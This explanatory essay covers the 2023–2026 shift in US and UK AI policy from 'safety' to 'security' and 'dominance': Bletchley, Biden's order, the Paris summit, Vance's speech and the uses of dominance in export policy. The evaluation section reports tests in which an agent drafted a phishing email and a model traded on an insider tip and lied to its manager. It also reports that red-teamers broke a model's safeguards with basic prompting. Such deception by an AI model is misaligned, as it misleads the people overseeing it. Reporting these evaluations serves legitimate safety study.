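# The 2025 shift from AI safety to AI security and dominance in US and UK policy

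## How AI safety became government policy, 2023 to January 2025

From 2023 until January 2025, the UK and US governments treated the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible source of severe harm, and each set up a public body to test it. Officials called this work AI safety. During 2025, the US government began to speak of winning a race and of American dominance, the UK government began to speak of security, and both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes. How much of the work itself changed is still disputed, and judging that requires knowing what the earlier policy covered.

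It concerned frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These systems write text and code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves.

### Asset, weapon, hazard

A government can see advanced AI as a strategic asset, like oil or shipbuilding, that makes whoever has more of it richer and stronger. On this view, the main danger is that a rival gets ahead. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and led by a former Google chief executive and a former deputy defense secretary, reasoned this way in 2021. Its members warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era", according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). They advised lawmakers to be cautious about regulation.

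Advanced AI can also be seen as a weapon. The harm then comes from what an enemy or a criminal could do with it, and the natural response is to restrict access to it, for example through export controls. The commission discussed these controls as a way to stop China and other adversaries from acquiring technology that they might use against the United States. The first Trump administration had already tightened them on several Chinese companies, most notably Huawei.

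People who see AI as a hazard expect it to cause severe harm no matter who owns it, including harm that nobody intends. A model that escapes its operators' control is as much a problem in California as in Shenzhen. They therefore favour shared tests and talks with rivals, which make much less sense to people who see AI as an asset or a weapon. Few officials hold only one of the three views, and most of the documents below mix them.

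The hazards fall into four groups. Misuse occurs when people use a model to do harm, such as by launching a cyber attack or making a chemical weapon. Malfunction is unintended harm from a model's failure, as when a model in a hospital gives a wrong answer and a patient suffers. Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act outside human direction and that people cannot readily correct. Harm to society spreads over many people at once, as when biased outputs affect thousands of applicants or convincing fakes reduce trust in information.

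Before 2025, "AI safety" covered a broad range of harms. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, defined it as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, deliberate or accidental, to anyone from a single person to the whole world. Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, acknowledged in her foreword that some of these risks were already hurting people but the existence of others was "more contentious and polarising".

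### What an evaluation is

The main tool of this policy was the evaluation, a structured test, before or after release, of what a model can do or tends to do. Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, described several evaluation techniques and gave early results from each.

The quickest technique is to ask a model questions with known answers. The institute put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models released between 2021 and 2023, and the share of correct answers rose from about 5% to 60%. Red-teaming is slower because experts have to work with a model to draw out dangerous abilities or break its safeguards. Working with the company Faculty AI, the institute found that users could break a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting, and that more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. An uplift study compares what people achieve with a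 model against what they achieve with existing tools such as web search, since a model that only repeats what a search engine would give adds little danger. The early evidence on uplift was thin. The institute reported that models might help novices with a limited number of cyber attack tasks, but it relied on expert judgement and had no comparison group working without AI.

In agent tests, evaluators give a model a goal and some tools and watch what it does. The research group METR instructed one agent to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted a deceptive email, but failed to set up an account to send it from. Another group, Apollo Research, had a model manage a simulated share portfolio. The group told the model that insider trading was illegal, pressured it over the firm's finances and had a fictional colleague pass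 it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and often lied when its fictional manager asked about the tip. The institute cautioned that this was a single example in a toy setting and was not evidence of how often models would behave this way in real use.

Evaluations could also measure harm to society. In one test, a model gave career advice to fictional teenagers. It suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time to a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents. When the parents were less affluent, it suggested this 13% of the time and usually recommended becoming a historian instead.

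The institute said that it would never designate a system "safe", that it kept its evaluation methods confidential so that nobody could game them, and that companies would still decide whether to release their models. It also depended on those companies for access to the models.

### Bletchley, Biden's order and the two institutes

British ministers were slow to take up AI safety. In 2018 a House of Lords committee concluded that the real risks of AI were "of a far more mundane" nature than superintelligent machines, and as late as July 2022 the government was asking regulators to focus on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical ones. Ritchie and colleagues attribute the change in attitude to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of that year. In April 2023 the government announced a taskforce with an initial £100 million. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*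 (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), it was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and became the AI Safety Institute in November.

AI safety became government policy at the first global AI Safety Summit, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a joint statement there. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, distinguishes "potential intentional misuse" from "unintended issues of control" and warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It also mentions bias, privacy and human rights. The declaration was not binding, but its practical results were an agreement between 11 countries and the leading companies to work together on safety evaluations,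 and an international review of the science led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist.

President Joe Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the summit opened. An executive order directs federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens by listing fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and risks to national security together as dangers of AI. Biden also treated AI as a national asset, writing that the speed of progress compelled the United States to lead.

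The sharpest part of the order dealt with "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, and the drafters gave three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyber attacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
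- evading human control or oversight through deception.

Under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, developers of such models had to report to the government on their training plans, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of their own red-team tests, including tests for help with biological weapons and for a model's ability to copy itself. Until the Commerce Department set other criteria, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full capacity, would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Britain put no comparable duty on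 developers.

The American institute followed on 1 November 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was at Bletchley. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST (2023) presented it as part of the response to Biden's order, with a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups to help develop tests. Araujo and colleagues counted about a dozen staff and $10 million in funding, compared with around £100 million and dozens of researchers at its London counterpart. Neither institute had regulatory powers. Some analysts already complained that such institutes were too narrow, either because they neglected national competitiveness and innovation or because they neglected fairness and bias.

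Britain co-hosted the second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, where 28 international partners agreed that frontier models should not have certain capabilities without suitable safeguards. *Our First Year*, an anniversary account by Ilott and Leung, the British institute's director and chief technology officer, reports that the text named chemical and biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight. Sixteen companies committed to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. As the summit began, the U.S. Department of Commerce published a strategic vision for its own institute and announced a global network of such bodies. By that November the network had ten members and was about to hold its first meeting, in San Francisco. The British institute had by then evaluated 16 models, several of them jointly with the Americans. Keir Starmer's government, in office since July,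 planned to establish the institute in law.

### Security before 2025

British officials wrote in the institute's founding paper that "both AI safety and security are in scope", and they promised to draw on the defence and national security community. They argued that the state had to do some of the testing itself because evaluations that touch national security require very sensitive knowledge, which private companies do not have. In February 2024, the institute chose chemical and biological capabilities and offensive cyber capabilities as its first priorities for misuse, because it judged that both could lead to large-scale harm.

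The American institute moved the same way, and more explicitly. On 20 November 2024 NIST announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The institute chaired the taskforce. Its other members came from the Department of Defense and its signals intelligence service, the National Security Agency; from the Energy Department and ten laboratories that it oversees; from Homeland Security and its cyber defence agency; and from the National Institutes of Health. They were to test advanced models together for dangers in nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Two months before Biden left office, NIST described the purpose in terms that would also have fitted policy a year later, as keeping American leadership in AI and preventing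 adversaries from misusing American innovation.

Security was already part of AI policy before 2025, within a wider programme that also covered biased career advice and models that deceive their managers.

### Safety and security as words

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not all *anquan* is the same"), Zhao (2026) urges Chinese engineers to adopt a separate term for security. Zhao borrows a distinction from the engineers Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety is about harm that a system does to its environment and security is about harm that the environment does to the system. A safety engineer worries about faults, design errors and accidents, none of which require an enemy, while a security engineer starts from an attacker with aims. The two overlap in practice, since an intruder who disables a train's brakes turns a security breach into a safety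 accident, but Zhao argues that one has to separate them before studying how they overlap.

Zhao opens with the renaming of the British institute as a vivid case of this difference, but the case is less tidy than the paper suggests because "AI security" has two meanings. Engineers use it to mean protecting models from attack and theft, and British officials defined it that way in 2023. The meaning that has prevailed in policy since 2025 is work on AI risks that affect national security and crime, chiefly weapons, cyber attacks and hostile states. If a criminal uses a chatbot to plan an attack on a hospital, that is a safety problem if the distinction depends on whether the AI causes or suffers the harm, but a security problem if it depends on whether an enemy is involved. Under the British definition of 2023 it was plainly a safety problem, because that definition included deliberate harm.

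Much of what officials now call AI security is what they used to call the misuse part of AI safety. Malfunction and most harm to society involve no attacker, so they fit the newer term poorly. Loss of control is harder to classify because it need not involve an outside attacker, but a model that deceives its operators behaves much like one.

### The events of 2025

Biden's order lasted until 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, when he revoked it by Executive Order 14148, as the statutory notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* record. The main events after that were these:

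- **23 January 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14179, printed in the Federal Register (2025), which makes AI dominance the stated goal and orders a review of everything done under Biden's order and a new action plan.
- **10–11 February 2025:** France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to Bletchley and Seoul.
- **14 February 2025:** The British government renames the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the initials AISI stay the same.
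- **3 June 2025:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turns the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **23 July 2025:** The White House publishes *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*.

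## The American case at Paris for putting opportunity before safety

The Trump administration first explained its view of AI to a gathering of other governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after taking office. In *Remarks*, a speech on the second day, Vice President JD Vance (2025) told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The same day, around sixty governments and regional bodies signed a closing statement, but the United States and Britain declined to.

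The French hosts had already given safety a minor place in the programme, so the summit's turn away from safety was not solely the Americans' doing. The statement contained very little about severe hazards, so the speech is a better guide to what the administration thought than its refusal to sign.

### A summit about adoption

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the summit, with Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India as co-host. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, contrasts it with the Bletchley summit, where the British had capped attendance at 100 people representing 30 countries. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris. The larger attendance made agreement harder but suited France's wish to attract investors. The French government announced that it had secured more than €109 billion in commitments.

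The Bletchley summit had been about the dangers of frontier models. The introduction to Alondra Nelson's remarks at the Élysée Palace lists the main themes at Paris as public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Macron advertised French nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", a play on Trump's "drill, baby, drill". In the Euronews report *'Devoid of any meaning'*, Davies (2025) compared the event to a tech fair and noted that a DJ closed the first day.

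People discussed severe hazards in Paris mostly at the side events. A week earlier, Yoshua Bengio and about 100 other experts had published the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that governments had agreed on at Bletchley. Bengio spent the summit moving between side events, some of which dealt with loss of human control. Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, called France "dangerously wrong" to dismiss the 298-page report. Many companies had also kept the promise they made at Seoul to write frameworks for managing the risks of their models, but according to CSIS, none of them presented its framework at the summit, and they showed new products instead.

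Macron had already made the summit receptive to Vance's argument. Vance acknowledged this, saying he liked to see a "deregulatory flavor" in many of the conversations there.

### What the statement contained

The signatories called their text the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published it with a list of signatories. It has six priorities:

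- wider access to AI, to narrow the digital divide between rich and poor countries;
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
- good conditions for innovation, without concentrating the market in a few firms;
- benefits for workers and labour markets;
- AI that is environmentally sustainable;
- closer international cooperation on governance.

The practical measures were a platform and incubator for public interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs.

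The signatories at Paris used the word "safety" several times and commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on it, so CSIS slightly overstated the change when it concluded that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. But at Bletchley, governments had warned of catastrophic harm from misuse and from problems of control. The only thing the Paris signatories called a risk was AI's effect on "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see. They did not mention weapons, cyber attacks or models that escape human control.

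Canada's list of signatories has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS counted 61, perhaps because of a late addition. China, India, Japan, Australia and every EU member state signed. Wildeford pointed out that Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines, which had all signed at Bletchley, were also missing.

### Two refusals with different reasons

On the day Britain declined to sign the declaration, a government spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said that ministers agreed with much of the text but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign other summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. Five months later Baroness Twycross (2025), a junior minister, gave the same explanation in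 a letter to a member of the House of Lords and added that the government still intended to introduce AI legislation.

Not everyone believed Britain's explanation for refusing to sign. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was difficult to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. Worldcrunch wrote that nobody seemed to know why Britain had refused. Before the summit closed, The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* had relayed reports that Britain would stay out after the Americans objected to the wording. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, saying, "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American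 partners.

The official reason fits the text, which does not mention national security, and the government's decision three days later to rename its AI Safety Institute. But it does not explain why Britain didn't sign a harmless statement and ask for more. A wish to stay close to Washington would explain that, though no British official has said so, and Britain could easily have had both motives.

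Reuters reported on the day that the American government "did not immediately explain" its decision not to sign the summit statement, and Davies found three days later that it still had not said exactly why. The press and CSIS had only reports of private objections to the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The text cannot have come as a surprise, because officials in Brussels had circulated it on 7 February, three days before the summit opened, as the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

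None of the reported American objections concerned AI hazards, though some of the coverage suggested otherwise. The headline of Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) made it sound as if the two countries had rejected safety, when the signatories had barely discussed it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, had itself urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. A government could refuse because it thought the statement too concerned with AI's harms or not concerned enough, and Britain's stated reasons put it closer to the second group.

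### Vance's four priorities

Vance began with a complaint about conferences. When people meet to discuss a new technology, he said, they tend to be too self-conscious and too averse to risk, and no technology he knew of called so clearly for the opposite. He then set out four points:

1. American AI will remain the "gold standard" worldwide, and the United States will be the partner of choice for other countries and businesses.
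2. Excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry "just as it's taking off", so the administration will encourage growth.
3. AI must stay free from ideological bias, and nobody will turn American AI into a tool for authoritarian censorship.
4. The administration will keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path", so that it creates jobs in the United States.

On his first point, Vance claimed that the United States has every layer of the AI stack, from chip design through algorithms to applications, and promised that Americans would keep building the most powerful systems at home with American chips. Trump had set out the same ambition in Executive Order 14179 the month before. Vance also invited other countries to take part, saying that America did not want to work alone but needed partners whose rules would foster AI rather than strangle it.

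The fourth point rests on Vance's prediction that AI would make people more productive and would "never replace human beings". He thought that industry leaders who talked about replacing workers were missing the point. His only evidence was his observation that most immediate uses, in law, medicine and manufacturing, supplement what workers do. Even if that was right in early 2025, it describes only the first applications of a technology he had compared to the steam engine, and doesn't show that later ones won't replace workers.

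### The argument from a young industry

Vance's second point, about timing, is the most important to his case. He argues that AI is at the start of something like a new industrial revolution, and that such revolutions depend on people who take risks. On this view, rules that discourage risk-taking now do far more damage than the same rules would in a mature industry. The losses are also hard to see, because nobody can identify a medicine that a start-up would have discovered if the rules hadn't deterred it.

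Vance cited European regulation as evidence. He said the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle content, had drawn American companies into policing opinions. He also said the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, burdened smaller firms with "endless legal compliance costs" or the risk of massive fines, and that some had blocked European users. By contrast, he said over half of an estimated $700 billion of AI spending in 2028 would probably be American, which he credited to the open regulatory environment in the United States.

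The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, gave the case its fullest support on the day of the speech. Its *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* argues that if governments overburden Western technology companies with cautious rules, autocratic states rather than more careful companies will fill the gap, and pluralism, free speech, privacy and civil rights will suffer everywhere. The institute therefore saw Vance's advice to Europe as an invitation, and thought Europeans needed to hear it even if it sounded arrogant.

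This is a serious argument. It gives people who care about the harms of AI a reason to worry about regulation, because a rule that slows careful developers can leave the field to careless ones. Whether being first is safest is a separate dispute. The argument also implies that regulators should account for the benefits their rules prevent, a responsibility they do not always accept.

Vance's argument is stronger than the evidence he gave for it. The two laws he criticised deal with online content and personal data, not the hazards of frontier models. Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, reported that he also attacked the EU's AI Act, but the transcript does not mention it. It is also unclear how much of Europe's lag in technology comes from regulation, since Vance complained of other problems in the same speech, including deindustrialisation and the loss of reliable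 power.

The American comparison is also incomplete, because the lead that Vance celebrated had grown under Biden, whose executive order imposed reporting duties during his last fifteen months in office. That was a short trial of a light requirement, so we can learn little from it about heavier rules, but it shows that a government can ask developers about hazards without visibly killing the industry. R Street described Biden's approach as "fundamentally fear-based", but that is hard to reconcile with his order, where he also wrote that the United States had to lead.

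### Do safety rules serve incumbents?

Vance then said that the people demanding regulation most aggressively were very often those who already had an advantage in the market. When "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

As in other industries, complying with a rule costs large and small firms similar amounts in lawyers and paperwork, but a large firm spreads the cost over far more revenue. A company that can afford to comply may welcome a rule that keeps out competitors who can't. Vance promised that his administration would not "snuff out" start-ups and graduate students, and that its laws would treat big and small developers alike.

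This is a sensible question to ask of any proposed rule, but it does not settle whether the rule is good. A rule that a company wants for selfish reasons may still prevent deaths, so one has to look at what the rule requires and of whom. The main reporting threshold in Biden's order was far beyond the reach of start-ups and graduate students, so the duty to report fell on the incumbents. The lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data might conceivably have applied to a university laboratory, and Vance's worry has more force there.

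The incumbents at the summit also disagreed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more" (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). In Anthropic's statement about the summit, Dario Amodei, the head of that rival company, called on governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety and security plans, and to help measure the dangers of their models, including through outside evaluators. Anthropic had published a plan of this kind in 2023, so a cynic could say that Amodei was asking the state to impose on others what his company already did, and that Altman was asking to be left alone. Because both men's motives can be questioned, suspicion of them doesn't help in choosing between the two proposals.

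Vance feared for American start-ups and for users whom large firms might censor, yet his government refused to sign a statement that listed avoiding market concentration among its six priorities. In remarks published by the UN, Secretary-General António Guterres also complained to the summit that power over AI "sits in the hands of a few", but his concern was for the developing countries that this left behind.

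### Authoritarian partners

Vance's sharpest warning was about authoritarian regimes, which he said had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their militaries, spy on people, capture foreign data and spread propaganda. He said his administration would block such efforts, protect American AI and chips "from theft and misuse", and close off adversaries' routes to dangerous capabilities. He also advised his hosts against buying cheap, heavily subsidised technology from these regimes, such as security cameras and 5G equipment. Doing so, he said, meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that wants to infiltrate its information systems.

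Vance did not name China in his warning, but there was little doubt which country he meant. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a capable free model the month before, and DW, the German broadcaster, reported the warning alongside the 17% fall in the chipmaker Nvidia's share price that followed the release. Worldcrunch reported that Vance had left the official dinner on the evening before the speech, just before the Chinese vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, began to speak.

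In this part of the speech, Vance treated AI as a weapon in the sense introduced earlier, something whose danger depends on who has it. On that view, the remedy is to keep it from the wrong people, and a joint declaration with China would not help with that. Someone who fears accidents or loss of control would see the same rivalry as a reason to include China.

### Did Vance reject hazards or only rules?

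Vance never denied that AI is dangerous, though his best-remembered line, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", can sound like a denial. When he spoke of regulation, he nearly always qualified the word. He opposed "excessive" regulation, "overregulation" and an "overly precautionary" regime, meaning one that restricts a technology until somebody has shown it to be safe. At the end of the speech he added that he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters".

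On a charitable reading, the American argument was that governments have limited attention and, after two summits on AI's dangers, should give some of it to the benefits. Someone could accept this and still want a well-staffed institute to test whether models can help people make biological weapons.

Putting opportunity before safety requires some view of how likely and how bad the neglected harms are, and Vance gave none. The transcript contains nothing about biological or chemical weapons, criminals or terrorists using AI, malfunction, or systems that evade human control. He never said which safety concerns still mattered. He did mention theft and misuse by hostile states, as well as one kind of harm to society. He complained of image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and promised that his administration would "ensure" that American systems were free of ideological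 bias. That promise is a demand about how developers build their models, so he evidently had no objection in principle to the government taking an interest in what AI systems do.

He made the same argument in his closing story. In Paris he had held a sword that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and it reminded him that weapons "dangerous in the wrong hands" can serve liberty and prosperity in the right ones. He suggested that people might see AI as dangerous too, but that holding back from it would endanger what Lafayette and the American founders had begun. The comparison works well for misuse but not at all for accidents or loss of control, because a sword has no behaviour of its own and is never dangerous to its owner in the way a deceptive model would be. Thinking of AI as a sword therefore leaves out half of Bletchley's concerns without anyone having to argue against them.

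The administration's choice of delegates supports a harsher reading. Three days before the summit opened, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) cited anonymous sources close to the planning. They said that the administration had scrapped plans for Commerce and Homeland Security officials to attend, and that the cancelled trips included those of US AI Safety Institute staff. The White House science office sent Lynne Parker, its principal deputy director, and Sriram Krishnan, its senior adviser on AI. The institute did not comment, and a new government may have ordinary reasons for trimming a delegation. Still, bringing the institute's staff would have been the obvious way to show that the administration was still considering safety.

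In his speech, Vance attacked a way of regulating AI and said almost nothing about the hazards that had prompted the regulation. Some of his supporters went further. R Street dismissed the earlier summits as "pessimistic and foreboding" and said interest groups there sought to slow or even pause AI development. A commentary in Tech Policy Press called the risks discussed at those summits far-fetched and welcomed the fact that Paris had largely ignored them. It also argued that the United States and Britain had made a mistake by not signing the summit statement, which would have confirmed that speculative risks had become a lower priority.

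### The replies

European leaders answered Vance directly but conceded a good deal. Macron told the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward", and presented Europe as a third way between America and China. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen spoke immediately after Vance, who did not stay to listen. She said that AI "has to be safe" and needs public confidence, then promised to cut red tape. Admiral Pierre Vandier, a NATO commander, was blunter, saying that people would one day have to find ways to control AI "or else we will lose control of everything".

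Researchers worried about catastrophe criticized both the speech and the statement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that "You cannot have innovation without safety". This challenges Vance's framing, because if customers and governments will not trust unsafe systems, safety work is part of building the industry and cannot wait. The physicist Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, blamed the refusals to sign on the statement's weakness. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger thezvi went through the speech passage by passage, judged much of what Vance said to be "at best wrong", and predicted that people would quote the hand-wringing line for a long time.

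Others were disappointed for different reasons. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, told Davies that the statement did not address harms researchers could already see, and he wanted more about unequal access to computing power. Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, thought that words such as "sustainable" and "inclusive" meant nothing without a shared definition, and that the signatories had "just committed to talking more" about fundamental rights. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact said that Britain's refusal to sign risked undercutting its credibility on safe AI.

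Amodei's reply is the most instructive because he agreed with much of the American case. He wanted democracies to stay ahead, and he wanted more attention to the supply of chips so that authoritarian states could not use AI to dominate the world militarily. But he called the summit a "missed opportunity". He expected AI systems comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He described the resulting dangers as security risks, including both terrorists seeking biological weapons and AI systems that deceive their users and pursue goals nobody intended. His position did not require a choice between leading in AI and taking its hazards seriously, and Vance had given no argument that such a choice was necessary.

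Shortly afterwards, Amodei discussed the summit on the podcast *Hard Fork*. In a passage Manton Reece (2025) transcribed on his blog, Amodei advised officials and company leaders to be careful what they said, because people would look back on it in 2026 and 2027. He thought that "some people" at the Paris conference "are going to look like fools".

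## What AI dominance means as an American goal

The administration calls the American lead that Vance promised in Paris "dominance". Officials use the word for at least five different things, some of which conflict. They have used it to defend selling advanced chips abroad, though they also want to keep such chips from rivals. The Pentagon wants the best AI for the armed forces but has excluded one of the leading American AI companies.

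### From leadership to dominance

Trump's first order on AI, the White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (February 2019), made it government policy to "sustain and enhance" America's scientific, technological and economic "leadership position" in AI. He wanted agencies to foster public trust, protect privacy and civil liberties, develop technical standards and work with allies. He also wanted them to open foreign markets to American AI while keeping critical technology away from adversaries, so the tension between selling and withholding technology predates the language of "dominance".

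Six years later, Trump's Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), kept the phrase "sustain and enhance" but changed the goal from leadership to "America's global AI dominance", to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It dropped the passages on public trust, privacy and technical standards. It took its definition of AI from an existing statute but did not define dominance. "Leadership" remained in the title and the opening lines, which suggests that the drafters saw no conflict between the two terms.

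At first the new goal had little content beyond removing Biden's rules. In its fact sheet about the order, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership*, the White House (2025) described Biden's policy as "unnecessary government control" over AI development and presented removing it as the way to enhance dominance.

The strongest wording came in July, in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the order had called for. In its opening statement, Trump called it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. They wrote that the country was in a race "to achieve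 global dominance", and a few lines later that Trump's order had called on it to "retain dominance", so it is unclear whether they thought America was already dominant. Elsewhere, the plan describes the United States as the current leader in models, computing hardware and data centre construction. If the country had yet to achieve dominance, the term apparently meant more than leading in these three areas.

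Officials have since changed their vocabulary again. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), published in November 2026 by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, called the United States "the global leader" in "super intelligence technology" and did not mention dominance.

### Five meanings

The simplest meaning is having the best models. "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", officials wrote at the start of the plan's section on innovation. This is the easiest of the five meanings to measure, because evaluators can give American and foreign models the same tests and compare the scores, or count the months until a rival catches up. The plan assigns this work to CAISI, the renamed American institute, which is to assess American and adversary systems and the state of international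 competition. Lighter regulation, research funding and faster permits for data centres and power plants all serve this goal.

In a White House (2025) release announcing the plan, Rubio also wanted to ensure that "the world continues to run on American technology". Dominance in this sense is a share of the world market for chips, models and applications. It could be measured by sales abroad and by how many foreign companies and governments build on American systems. A country could do well by this measure with the second-best model if it were cheaper or easier to obtain. On the day the plan appeared, Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of the "American AI technology stack". Under the plan, the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose export packages, and bodies such as the Export-Import Bank help to close the deals.

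The plan's support for open models also serves the goal of market share. Anyone may download and modify these models, and officials hoped that American ones would become the global standard in some areas of business and research. Chinese laboratories can download them too, which an official will accept more readily if the priority is wide use of American models rather than the largest possible lead over rivals.

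Some officials expect control of technical standards to follow from market share. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wrote in America's AI Action Plan. This is plausible for informal standards, which arise when other companies copy the leading product, but less so for the formal specifications that committees agree in bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Officials also complained in the plan that Chinese companies had influenced work in such bodies while trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. If those companies could do that without the largest ecosystem, size alone does not determine formal standards, and a government also has to send competent people to the meetings. The plan gives that task to the State and Commerce Departments. A fair measure of American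 influence would be how often foreign buyers and regulators adopt specifications that Americans wrote.

For the Pentagon, the plan's goal is "global military preeminence". Officials proposed to track it through "AI net assessments", in which the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies would regularly compare how widely American, competing and adversary security establishments use AI. These would show who has adopted the technology, but not necessarily who would win a war with it. The policies include automating military workflows, building a virtual proving ground for autonomous systems and agreeing with cloud companies that the military gets priority on computing power in a national emergency.

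The last meaning of dominance is freedom from other countries' rules. In Paris, Vance complained about European privacy and content laws. In the plan, officials extended the complaint to the United Nations, the G7 and other bodies, arguing that too many of their efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct at odds with American values. One could measure this freedom by counting the foreign laws that force American companies to change their products, and the policy for achieving it is diplomacy against such rules. Yet the same officials wanted allies to adopt American export controls, and suggested tariffs against those who sold adversaries what America withheld. Opposing foreign rules while pressing allies to follow American ones is coherent only if dominance means being the country that writes the rules.

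### Chips for the Gulf and chips for China

Chip exports bring these meanings into conflict. Every advanced chip an American company sells abroad increases both the American share of the market and the buyer's computing capacity to train and run its own models.

White House officials dealt with this in the plan by offering the full AI stack to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" while seeking to deny adversaries the computing power behind new military capabilities. Sales to the Gulf fit that policy. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and justified the sales as promoting American AI dominance.

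Here dominance means market share and alliances. Two rich countries build their AI on American hardware and have less reason to buy Chinese hardware. The sales do not in themselves improve American models. They also put some computing power outside direct American control, so the department attached security and reporting conditions.

The sorting only works if the chips and their use stay with the approved buyer. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as Washington tightened its controls on China. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in data centres in those countries. In 2025 the administration also abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden measure from that January that would have limited advanced chip exports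 to most of the world, and did not replace it for a year and a half. Officials would have judged the Southeast Asian boom a success or a failure depending on whether they cared more about chip sales or about Chinese models.

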